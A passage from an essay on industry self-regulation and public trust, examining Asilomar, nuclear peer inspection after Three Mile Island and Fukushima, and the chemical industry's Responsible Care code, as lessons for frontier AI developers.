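By 1978, members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission with a majority of non-scientists. None of the bills became law, partly because scientists lobbied against them and partly because the evidence was changing. At a meeting in Falmouth in 1977, experts concluded that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used, was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut pathogen. In February 1978 Berg drafted a new letter, never published, in which he counted more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA and reported no sign of harm to people or the environment.

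The absence of accidents under strict precautions cannot by itself show that the precautions were unnecessary. The findings on K-12 were better evidence, because they concerned the hazard directly. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern.

The surviving polls came too late to show how Asilomar affected public trust. The best is a Harris survey of 1,273 American adults in late 1986, published in the Office of Technology Assessment's *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1987). Two-thirds thought genetic engineering would make life better for everyone, although about half thought its products were at least somewhat likely to pose a serious danger. 82 per cent wanted the research to continue, and 77 per cent agreed that the danger made strict regulation necessary, though by then the NIH had removed most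 of its restrictions.

*The Impact of Activist Pressures on Recombinant DNA Research*, a survey of 430 researchers in the field, found that most believed public attention had benefited them, while 34 per cent felt it had harmed them.

### Earned trust or a narrowed question

The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research* credits the scientists with earning the public's trust by stepping back from exciting experiments. It quotes Berg's defence that the country avoided restrictive legislation and that scientists gained in the long run from being open. But a bill can fail without anyone becoming more trusting, and the years right after Asilomar were the most hostile the field had known. Baltimore has since said that things would have been a lot worse without the conference, which may be true but can't be tested.

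Critics object to what the conference left out. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted in GMWatch (2025), wrote that it dealt with "the means, not the ends", meaning the safety of the tools and not whether anyone should use them to alter human beings. In a January 2025 essay in *Science*, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, J. Benjamin Hurlbut argued that this kind of self-regulation may win acquiescence for a while but has ultimately bred "reactive distrust". The later dispute over modified crops fits that description, though it also had other causes.

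Part of the criticism goes too far. The biologists could agree in four days largely because they kept to laboratory safety, which they knew something about. They had no special authority on whether to redesign people, so a vote on it at Asilomar would have meant little. But they did not arrange for anyone else to take up the wider questions, and they ignored the letter that asked for a public role even in decisions about laboratory safety.

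They also kept some important secrets and failed to notice others. According to Cobb, Berg learned a few weeks before the conference that Stanford and the University of California had secretly moved to patent a key technique. Cobb thinks the whole exercise would have looked like a way of getting rich if this had come out. Members of the friendly Soviet delegation were involved in a secret biological weapons programme. Confidence in the agreement therefore depended partly on people not knowing these facts, and nobody was responsible for uncovering them.

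For the fiftieth anniversary, in February 2025, organisers brought about 300 people to Asilomar, including young researchers, social scientists, critics of biotechnology and members of Indigenous communities. They produced 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only a tenth of the participants. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) contrasts these with the scientists' promise in 1975 to restrict their own work, which the NIH could turn into rules. The 2025 participants mostly asked other people to act, which left a regulator with little to adopt.

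Inviting more people does not necessarily make agreement impossible. The 2025 meeting also covered five broad themes, from weapons to environmental release, while the first meeting covered only one. The Cambridge board had no experts among its members and still agreed on detailed rules, because it had a single question to answer and months to answer it.

### What made agreement easier

In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, said that so few people could do this work in 1975 that it was possible to keep it more or less under control. Most of them knew each other and relied on the same public funders. Because no accident had happened yet, no one had a failure to hide or a reason to blame a rival for one.

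The scientists were still competitors. In 1971 Watson had threatened to force a young NIH virologist, Andrew Lewis, to hand over virus samples he was withholding for safety reasons. But a biologist who paused for seven months risked losing a discovery and had no company revenue at stake. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, after the rules were in place. The NIH had lifted most restrictions by October 1980, when Genentech's shares doubled in value on their first day of trading.

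Frontier developers are also few, and some of them now call for a way to slow down. But they have to reach agreement while competing for customers, and no public funder can make compliance a condition of funding them. They may start with less credibility than the biologists had. In the 1986 survey, 86 per cent of Americans were inclined to believe what university scientists said about the risks of a genetically engineered product, but only 45 per cent would believe the company that made it.

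## American nuclear power after Three Mile Island: operators inspected one another

American electricity companies began to inspect each other's nuclear plants only after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in March 1979, whereas the biologists at Asilomar had agreed on precautions before anything went wrong. The companies' inspection scheme is one of the strictest that any industry has set up for itself, and their plants now run far more smoothly than they did in 1979. But public support for nuclear power kept falling for years after the scheme began, and later changes in support often had little to do with how well the companies ran their plants.

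### The accident and the week that followed

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown and still needs cooling. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators also misread the water level and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

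The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material, and people living nearby received, on average, less radiation than a chest X-ray gives. But officials kept contradicting each other. On the first morning, the state's lieutenant governor told reporters that everything was under control. That afternoon he said the situation was more complicated than the company had led him to believe. Two days later, staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, misunderstood a radiation reading and recommended an evacuation. The governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. NRC experts then warned that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode, before working out that it contained too little oxygen to burn. About 140,000 people left the area.

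*Three Mile Island* (2019), a history by the NRC's historian, ranks the accident as the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear regulation. President Carter asked John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College, to lead an inquiry. The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979 that the basic problems were with people more than equipment. Companies had trained their operators poorly and assumed that any plant that met the regulations was safe. The NRC had concentrated on licensing new plants and had no reliable way to learn from small failures at existing ones.

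One such failure, in September 1977, closely resembled the accident. The same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency water. They noticed the valve after about twenty minutes, and the reactor was running at low power, so no damage followed. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors urged it to warn its other customers, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

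The Kemeny Commission wanted a stricter regulator, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do so.

### Inspections, grades and insurance

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a non-profit in Atlanta, and every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. The fullest public description of its methods comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO after the 2010 spill as a possible model for oil companies.

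At the time, a plant inspection took five or six weeks and about 20 people. A third of them were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site, where it watched the operators deal with emergencies in a simulator. It wrote a report, and the plant had to explain what it would do about each problem. INPO has since made some visits smaller at plants with good records, but inspectors still visit about every two years. They check plants against INPO's standards, which often go further than NRC rules.

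INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. When the Deepwater Horizon commission reported, about 40 per cent of sites were receiving a 1 and only 10 to 15 per cent a 3 or 4. At a conference each November, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room, without their staff, and reads out every site's grade. A chief executive whose plant has received a 4 must immediately explain why. At a dinner for everyone at the conference, INPO names only the plants that received a 1.

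This gives chief executives a personal reason to know what is happening in their reactors. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always had a clear picture of his company's nuclear station but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010).

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual company that insures nuclear plants' own buildings and equipment, also sees INPO's assessments and charges lower premiums to sites with better grades. A utility that left INPO would have to convince the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight elsewhere, and would probably lose its coverage. Nuclear operators therefore have almost no way to escape punishment by resigning, as members of an ordinary trade association can. No utility has tried to leave.

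INPO describes its remaining powers in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the United States published in May 2026. If a member ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive speaks to the member's chief executive and then to its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend its membership. If INPO finds that a plant has broken federal rules and the utility does not report it, INPO must make sure the NRC hears about it.

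Joseph Rees's 1994 study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, explained why competitors' embarrassment mattered so much to these executives. After Three Mile Island, they believed that one more serious accident at any plant could put them all out of business. The five imaginary AI firms share a reputation in the same way, and the nuclear industry took its shared reputation seriously enough to pay for inspectors. But Rees did not think peer pressure worked alone. He compared the NRC to a gorilla in the closet that INPO could let out if a member refused to listen.

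INPO also does not lobby, because it believes promoting nuclear power would damage its credibility. The American Petroleum Institute wrote the oil industry's safety standards and also lobbied for the industry. Industry representatives told the Deepwater Horizon commission that the institute's standards had sunk to a "lowest common denominator" that almost any company could meet.

### Peach Bottom

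INPO's methods had their hardest test at the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a confidential letter to a member of the company's board in January 1988. Austin, a senior executive at the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988), and it later entered the agency's public files.

INPO's inspectors warned the chief executive in December 1984 that the plant's performance was declining. A year later they gave it a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive and sent a small team back to check progress. After operators mishandled the control rods, he also travelled to Philadelphia for a private talk. In late 1986 the grade improved from 5 to 4.

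Nobody had yet stopped the operators from sleeping on duty. The company had hired six General Electric engineers to sit with each shift and make its conduct more professional. When complaining to managers had no effect, the engineers went to the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut on 31 March 1987. In later interviews, witnesses described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

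The company blamed the operators, but INPO repeatedly blamed the executives. A panel that INPO assembled from other utilities objected that head office would not accept responsibility. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the board that the company's basic approach had not changed. INPO inspected the plant again in September and gave it another 5. When the inspectors presented their findings, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised.

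In January 1988 Pate wrote directly to the company's board. He argued that operators had become scapegoats while nobody at head office had been held accountable, and that moving the same managers into new posts would solve little. He also asked the company to send copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the chairman of the NRC. Several top executives lost their jobs, and other utilities saw how much influence INPO had.

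The Deepwater Horizon commission says INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but Pate attributed it to the reports of sleeping operators. His letter is better evidence, because he wrote it within a year of the shutdown and had every reason to credit INPO. The commission also says a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after its first 5. INPO identified the trouble early but could not make the company act. The people responsible were removed only after whistleblowers had gone to the regulator and the regulator had closed the plant.

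The NRC was using this power widely. An NRC list from the period names nine reactors at five plants, including both at Peach Bottom, that had to stay shut until the NRC approved their return. Also on the list was Rancho Seco, which belonged to the public electricity utility in Sacramento, California. The NRC allowed it to restart in 1988, but the city's voters owned the plant and could withdraw its social licence at the ballot box. In June 1989 they voted to close it for good.

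### How much safer, and because of whom

American plants have improved. In the early 1980s a typical reactor had several unplanned emergency shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. The average capacity factor, the share of its maximum output that a plant produces, rose from 56 per cent in 1980 to 88 per cent in 2000 and has since stayed around 90. An emergency shutdown means a safety system has worked, so fewer shutdowns are a good sign only because they mean fewer faults. The capacity factor mainly measures reliability, although plants that break down often are rarely safe.

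The improvement has not been steady. Emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years at record lows, and INPO traced many of them to pumps, turbines and transformers.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved. Every American operator joined, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as they did for the chemical industry's weaker code. The timing only partly supports giving INPO the credit. The average capacity factor was 57 per cent in 1987, hardly higher than in 1980, and began its long climb after the Peach Bottom affair, when INPO had more influence. But the NRC had also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, and plants lost output in the early 1980s while they installed the equipment. In the 1990s several states opened their electricity markets to competition, and companies that specialised in nuclear power bought plants from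 smaller utilities. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that these changes raised the output of the affected reactors by about 10 per cent. Some of the worst plants also closed, which by itself raised the average.

Jeff Place, an INPO vice president, said in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) that the utilities' own staff deserved most of the credit. He is probably right, but INPO's most distinctive contribution may be giving plants a way to learn from one another's small failures, which the Kemeny Commission had found missing. Members must now report such events, and INPO can require every plant to act on the lessons, so an engineer's warning about a stuck valve is much less likely to be lost today.

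### What nobody saw at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, where a similar incident had preceded the Three Mile Island accident, later had a near miss. In March 2002, workers there found that acid leaking from a cracked nozzle had eaten a football-sized hole through some 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a lining less than a centimetre thick, which was never designed for the purpose, still held in the hot, pressurised water.

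Boric acid had been leaking for years, leaving rust-coloured deposits that staff saw but did not clean off. INPO's visiting experts had not recognised the danger. The NRC's published indicators for the plant were all green, the best rating. In late 2001 the NRC, worried by cracks at similar reactors, had drafted an order requiring the plant to shut for inspection by the end of the year. It then agreed to let the owner, FirstEnergy, wait until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later found that a wish to spare the company expense had strongly influenced this decision.

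So the private inspectors and the public regulator both failed. A second layer of oversight is less useful if it relies on the same reassuring signs as the first. The lining had held, and most Americans never heard about the incident. Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years, and FirstEnergy paid more than $30 million in penalties. In 2003 INPO began special visits to check for this kind of leak and corrosion, and in 2004 it published principles for a strong safety culture.

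### Better plants, uncertain support

CBS News, at first with the New York Times, asked Americans over three decades whether they approved of building more nuclear plants. The table shows their answers alongside the average capacity factor recorded by the US Energy Information Administration.

| Year | Approved of more plants | Average capacity factor | Recent event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 69% | 63% | |
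| 1979 | 46% | 58% | Three Mile Island |
| 1986 | 34% | 57% | Chernobyl |
| 2008 | 57% | 91% | High oil prices |
| 2011 | 43% | 89% | Fukushima |

Support was higher in 2008, when plants ran well, than in 1986, when many ran badly. But the two largest falls after 1979 followed accidents in the Soviet Union and Japan, which American operators could not have prevented. Opinion also shifted considerably during years when American plants performed about equally well. In Gallup's polls, which ask a different question, 62 per cent favoured nuclear energy in 2010, 44 per cent in 2016 and 61 per cent in 2025. Fuel was cheap in 2016, while by 2025 people were worrying about electricity supplies and many wanted power without carbon emissions. These are judgements about whether the country needs nuclear power, and they are weak evidence of trust in the companies that run it. Much of the recovery looks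 like what Suchman calls pragmatic legitimacy.

Utilities had sharply cut their orders for reactors before Three Mile Island, from about 40 in 1973 to only two in 1978, the year before the accident, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. They eventually cancelled every order placed after 1973, but they finished many older projects, and the number of working reactors rose from about 70 in 1979 to about 110 in 1990. The Deepwater Horizon commission blamed the reaction to Three Mile Island for keeping the industry from expanding for more than thirty years. The accident did hurt the industry through delays and new requirements, but the business was already doing badly before the accident damaged public trust.

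Better operation did not revive reactor construction, and inspecting existing plants could not have fixed the problems of building new ones. The first two reactors both ordered and completed since the 1970s, at Vogtle in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost about $35 billion. Builders abandoned two similar reactors in South Carolina in 2017.

Local opinion, permission and profit were only loosely connected in the case of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. In 1982 voters in three nearby counties opposed restarting it by about two to one in a non-binding ballot. The NRC let it restart in 1985, and it ran until 2019, when its owner closed it because it was losing money. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy its electricity for 20 years if the owner reopened it.

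### Private reports and a public that cannot read them

INPO's reports go to the utility they cover and its insurer. INPO removes the site's name before it shares a lesson with other plants. Members agree to keep the reports out of lawsuits and not to use them for competitive advantage. INPO argues that plant workers speak frankly because they expect the information to stay private, and that they would stop if outsiders misused it.

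This is a good argument for keeping what an individual told an inspector secret, because a worker who admits to a mistake should not have to see it reported in the press. It is a weaker argument for hiding the final grade, which a chief executive already has to hear in front of rivals. Publishing grades might still do harm, since companies would contest every low grade and inspectors would be tempted to soften them. Nobody has tested this, because INPO has never published its grades.

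A group founded by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader asked the NRC for INPO reports it held, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them secret. The court reasoned that companies would stop volunteering such information if the government released it. INPO is exempt from tax as a charity because it relieves the government of a burden, although the public cannot see its findings.

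INPO wants to halve the number of "consequential events", the lesser failures that can lead to serious ones, by 2030. Its chapter for the NRC, written in January 2025, described the goal as challenging. A year later Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten the target every year. Both statements may be true, but outsiders have no figures from INPO to check them against.

Confidentiality probably helped INPO make plants safer, but it also meant that INPO could do little directly for public trust. O'Neill's distinction applies because the operators became more trustworthy without giving people much evidence of it. The evidence people do have comes from the NRC, which publishes inspection reports and performance indicators for each reactor. A private inspector can be useful alongside a public one, although at Davis-Besse the public indicators were wrong too.

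The arrangement therefore depends on the NRC remaining strong. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to license reactors faster. Place said that INPO's relations with the agency had not changed. But he also said that INPO had had little contact with some new reactor companies, and warned that a serious event at any of their plants would hurt the whole industry. Some of these newcomers want non-disclosure agreements to protect their designs before they will talk. In 1979 most utilities were regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by helping one another. An INPO for AI, which several people have proposed, would start with firms much more like the newcomers than like those utilities.

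### Japan after Fukushima

Japan's operators also had a body, founded in 2005, for reviewing each other's plants, and they belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry set up after Chernobyl. Neither prevented the disaster at Fukushima Daiichi. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant and cut off its power. Three reactors melted down, and about 160,000 people left their homes. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but had not raised the plant's defences.

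The biggest difference from the United States was the regulator. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. An independent commission appointed by parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was man-made and that the industry had captured its regulator. Japan therefore lacked the feared regulator that Rees called the "gorilla in the closet". TEPCO already had a reputation for dishonesty, having admitted in 2002 to falsifying safety records. In 2016 it admitted that its president had told staff not to use the word "meltdown" in the first weeks of the disaster.

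Distrust spread to every operator. By May 2012 all of Japan's reactors had stopped, although most had survived the earthquake undamaged. That September the government created a separate Nuclear Regulation Authority, with the power to keep reactors shut until they met much tougher standards. The operators founded a new peer-review body modelled on INPO. The first reactor restarted under the new rules in August 2015, and 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the disaster had restarted by the end of 2025.

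Public opinion recovered slowly. In polls by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun, more people opposed restarts than favoured them for over a decade. In February 2023, a majority (51 per cent) favoured them for the first time. The regulator had been at work for ten years by then, but the change also came within a year of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which had pushed up the price of imported fuel.

The licence to restart is partly social. No law gives a provincial governor a veto, yet operators do not restart a plant until the governor and the host town agree. Utilities in western Japan obtained that agreement first. Their reactors were of a different type and needed fewer changes, but the utilities were also not TEPCO. At TEPCO's largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Niigata, two reactors passed the regulator's safety review in 2017. The regulator then found serious security lapses, including an employee's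 use of a colleague's pass to enter the control room, and barred the plant from operating until the end of 2023.

Niigata's governor agreed to the restart in November 2025. In a provincial survey that autumn, about 60 per cent of residents said the conditions for a restart had not been met, and nearly 70 per cent were worried about TEPCO running the plant. The company had promised the province 100 billion yen over ten years. It started the first reactor in January 2026, stopped it within days because of an alarm in the control-rod system, and started it again in February. Also in January, another operator, Chubu Electric, admitted that it might have manipulated earthquake data in its application to restart the Hamaoka plant, and the regulator suspended its review.

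## The chemical industry after Bhopal: a safety code without penalties

American chemical companies, like Japan's nuclear operators, found that a disaster at one company's plant could turn people against all of them. In 1989 they adopted a safety code called Responsible Care, which covered risks ranging from factory waste to lorry accidents. But for more than a decade members did not have to let outsiders check their compliance, and their trade association says it expelled nobody. Researchers have since measured the code's effects on pollution, accidents and share prices, with mixed results.

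### A leak in India

On the night of 2 December 1984, more than 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous chemical used to make pesticides, leaked from a plant in Bhopal, India, majority-owned by the American company Union Carbide. Broughton (2005), in *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, counts at least 3,800 immediate deaths. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* (2017) gives estimates of 10,000 deaths in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. Union Carbide at first tried to distance itself from legal responsibility but eventually paid $470 million. Broughton considers this sum small because it was based on underestimates of how many people the gas had reached and how badly it had hurt them.

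Investors also sold shares in chemical companies that had nothing to do with Bhopal. *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value* (Blacconiere and Patten, 1994) found that these companies' shares fell less if they had already told shareholders more about their environmental affairs. Insurers became wary of any business that handled chemicals, even one that posed no danger to the public. A broker quoted by Barnett and King said Bhopal had given insurers "an excuse to say no".

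Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, called the Bhopal disaster an issue for the whole industry. Anderson had an obvious reason to spread the blame, but executives at other companies agreed. Dave Buzelli, then a vice president of Dow Chemical, recalled realising that a company could have the best record in the world and still suffer from a rival's accident.

Between 1980 and 1990, the proportion of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and the proportion with an unfavourable opinion rose from 40 to 58 per cent, according to trade association figures cited in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Bhopal was probably not the only cause, since opinion was already poor in 1980. The industry's polls also showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

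The public thought much better of drug companies than of chemical companies, even though drug companies also make chemicals and a 1998 study attributed more than 100,000 American deaths a year to the side effects of medicines. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, suggests that patients feel the benefit of a medicine themselves, whereas chemical companies mostly sell to other manufacturers. People heard about the leaks but rarely noticed the chemical industry's part in the goods they bought.

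### Members marked their own work

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Canadian companies had started a programme of the same name a few years earlier, and by 2000 there were versions in 45 countries, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

The American version had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The practices specified what companies should set up but let them choose what results to aim for. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste but did not specify their size. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices.

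Each company's chief executive signed a yearly report on its progress. Until 1996, only a consultant hired to add up the results knew how each company was doing. That year the association's board decided to give the names of the slowest members to one of its committees, which urged them to do more. A board member described the approach, which carried no penalties, as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

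From 1994, a company could ask for a review of its management. The reviewers included managers from other chemical companies and someone from the local community. They checked, for instance, that the company had a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan would work. The company then decided who could read the report.

The association had reasons to be lenient. Punishing members risked violating antitrust law, and the association depended on their fees. A company that resigned would stop paying those fees but still benefit from the association's lobbying.

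Firms that distribute chemicals adopted a stricter code in 1991. Nash's account allows a comparison of the two as they stood in 2000.

| | Manufacturers | Distributors |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews on site | Optional; about half had had one | Compulsory every three years |
| Reviewers | A team assembled by the association's consultant | An independent company |
| Response to firms that refused or lagged | Persuasion | Loss of membership: three firms in 1995, at least nine more later |
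| Publication of each firm's results | Not required | Not required |

The distributors adopted a stricter code because the manufacturers insisted on it. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check on the companies that handled their products, and many contracts let them inspect a distributor at any time. Distributors preferred one common inspection to a separate one from every supplier. Manufacturers were evidently more willing to have their business partners inspected than to accept compulsory inspection themselves. It is unknown whether the stricter code made distributors safer, and Nash called for research on the question.

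### Members did not cut pollution faster

Bhopal also helped produce a law that let outsiders test whether the code worked. In 1986 Congress gave communities a right to know about the chemicals used near them, and from 1987 manufacturers above a certain size had to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they belonged to the trade association.

King and Lenox used these reports to study 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each substance by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each branch of the industry in each year, they then estimated what a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit:

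expected emissions = *a* + *b* × size + *c* × size²

A plant scored badly if it emitted more than this and well if it emitted less. Each firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more.

Firms with worse scores were more likely to be members, as were larger firms, better-known firms and those in dirtier branches of the industry. The dirtier firms may have joined to shield themselves from criticism, but they also had more to learn from other members, so a firm's bad record when it joined does not prove a bad motive.

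More tellingly, members' scores then improved more slowly than those of non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used fixed effects, a method that removes lasting differences between firms by following each firm over time. But that method can estimate the programme's effect only from firms that change their membership, and few did. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

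The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention to the firms outside it. The industry could truthfully advertise a large fall in pollution even though its code had not measurably reduced pollution by the firms that signed it.

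Comparisons of this kind can mislead because firms choose whether to join. If the firms that find pollution hardest to control are the most eager to join, the code will look useless even if it helps them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a plant's owner joins but do not directly affect the plant's emissions.

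An earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, the code also covers its plant in Louisiana, for a reason that has nothing to do with Louisiana. Comparing many such plants with similar ones outside the programme shows the effect of membership itself. The method would overstate the programme's benefit if Dow took cleaner technology from New Jersey to Louisiana, and understate it if Dow moved its dirtiest work there.

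The published study, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so the increase equalled nearly four years of cuts. The earlier working paper, which covered fewer plants, found no average effect on pollution per employee, and increases of 7 to 9 per cent only in some versions of the calculation. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither paper found that membership reduced pollution on average.

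Researchers could make these comparisons because many chemical firms stayed outside the programme. If every frontier developer signed an agreement, researchers would have no outsiders to compare them with, as happened with INPO.

### Fewer accidents and calmer investors

The same two economists reached a much more favourable result on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the figure was 0.66. The larger estimate assumes that official pressure over pollution affects a firm's accidents only by making it more likely to join. This is doubtful, because a firm under pressure might also run its plants more carefully. Matching cannot account for unrecorded differences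 between members and non-members. But both methods suggest that membership reduced accidents, and even the smaller figure implies savings of $180 million a year.

A code without penalties may have worked better on accidents than on routine emissions because firms already had a strong reason to prevent accidents. In Barnett and King's data, a typical accident cost the firm responsible about 1.4 per cent of its share value, and a death cost it another 2.6 per cent. Firms therefore had reason to learn how others avoided accidents, and members met regularly to share that knowledge. Routine emissions mainly harm the people who live nearby, so a firm gains less by reducing them.

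Barnett and King asked whether one firm's accident still hurt other firms once the programme had begun. They collected 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that killed or injured someone, excluding Bhopal, and tracked the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations. For each firm, they worked out how its shares normally moved with the stock market, then added up the departures from that pattern over the five days after an accident. If a share would normally have risen by 1.2 per cent over those days but rose by only 0.2 per cent, the accident had apparently lowered its price by 1 per cent.

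| Period | Average loss to other firms in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| 1980 to Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Bhopal to the start of Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| 1990 to 2000 | Negligible |

Barnett and King tested whether the improvement simply reflected fading memories of Bhopal and found no support for that explanation. The improvement was in how accidents at member firms affected other firms, and members gained no more from it than non-members did, so a firm could get the protection without joining.

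Many firms joined anyway. Lenox concluded in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (2006) that they did so to maintain something useful to the whole industry. This explanation best fits a company as large as Du Pont, which had so much to lose from the industry's bad reputation that joining was worthwhile even with some free riders.

Barnett and King think better communication calmed investors. Members gave thousands of plant tours, met local officials, and helped each other respond when something went wrong. The manager of a city with an Exxon chemical plant said after a visit that the company's openness had removed many old fears. Nash describes a study of 16 medium-sized members in which nearly all had become more involved with their neighbours, and many interviewees thought this was the whole point of the programme. But Barnett and King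 did not measure communication, so their explanation is a plausible guess.

Responsible Care thus protected the industry's reputation while its members did no better than other firms at reducing pollution. A neighbour reassured by a plant tour might still have been breathing more toxic air than someone living near a similar plant outside the programme. But the programme was more than a publicity exercise. If members were having fewer accidents, investors had some reason to treat each new accident as bad luck rather than as a sign of danger across the industry.

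Investors' reactions are also a poor guide to public opinion. Investors care about an accident because it may bring lawsuits, new rules or lost sales, and those worries can fade while people near the plant remain angry. The polls that King and Lenox cite end in 1990, when the programme was only months old, so they cannot show whether it improved public opinion.

### Outside certification

The industry at first resisted King and Lenox's findings. By October 2002, when Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) covered the research, it replied that the programme had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added compulsory security measures that outsiders would verify. Lenox agreed that the industry was getting cleaner but gave most of the credit to public pressure and greater efficiency.

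Customers also wanted better checks. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their main suppliers to get certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The chemical association argued that Responsible Care was at least as good, but Ford wanted an independent auditor.

From 2005 every member had to obtain outside certification. Basta, writing in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, called the programme's development "remarkable" for an industry that may have started it only to head off regulation. In an article for the Tuck School of Business, King also praised the industry for changing the programme's leadership and creating a way to discipline members. He cited newer research in which members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste, but that research came out in 2005, too early to show what compulsory certification had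 achieved.

Two later studies compared how members' plants and other chemical plants changed after 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used records from 1,136 plants over the same period and found no statistically significant effect on accidents.

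Certification may still have helped despite these results. Serious accidents are rare, which makes a modest improvement hard to detect, and many members had gone through the optional reviews before 2005. But certifiers mainly examine how a company manages its plants, so an auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste even if its waste has not fallen.

Responsible Care is still a condition of membership in the American Chemistry Council, and members still need outside certification. Both studies end in 2010, so they cannot show whether audits since then have worked any better.

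## Genetically modified food in Europe: public refusal despite assurances of safety

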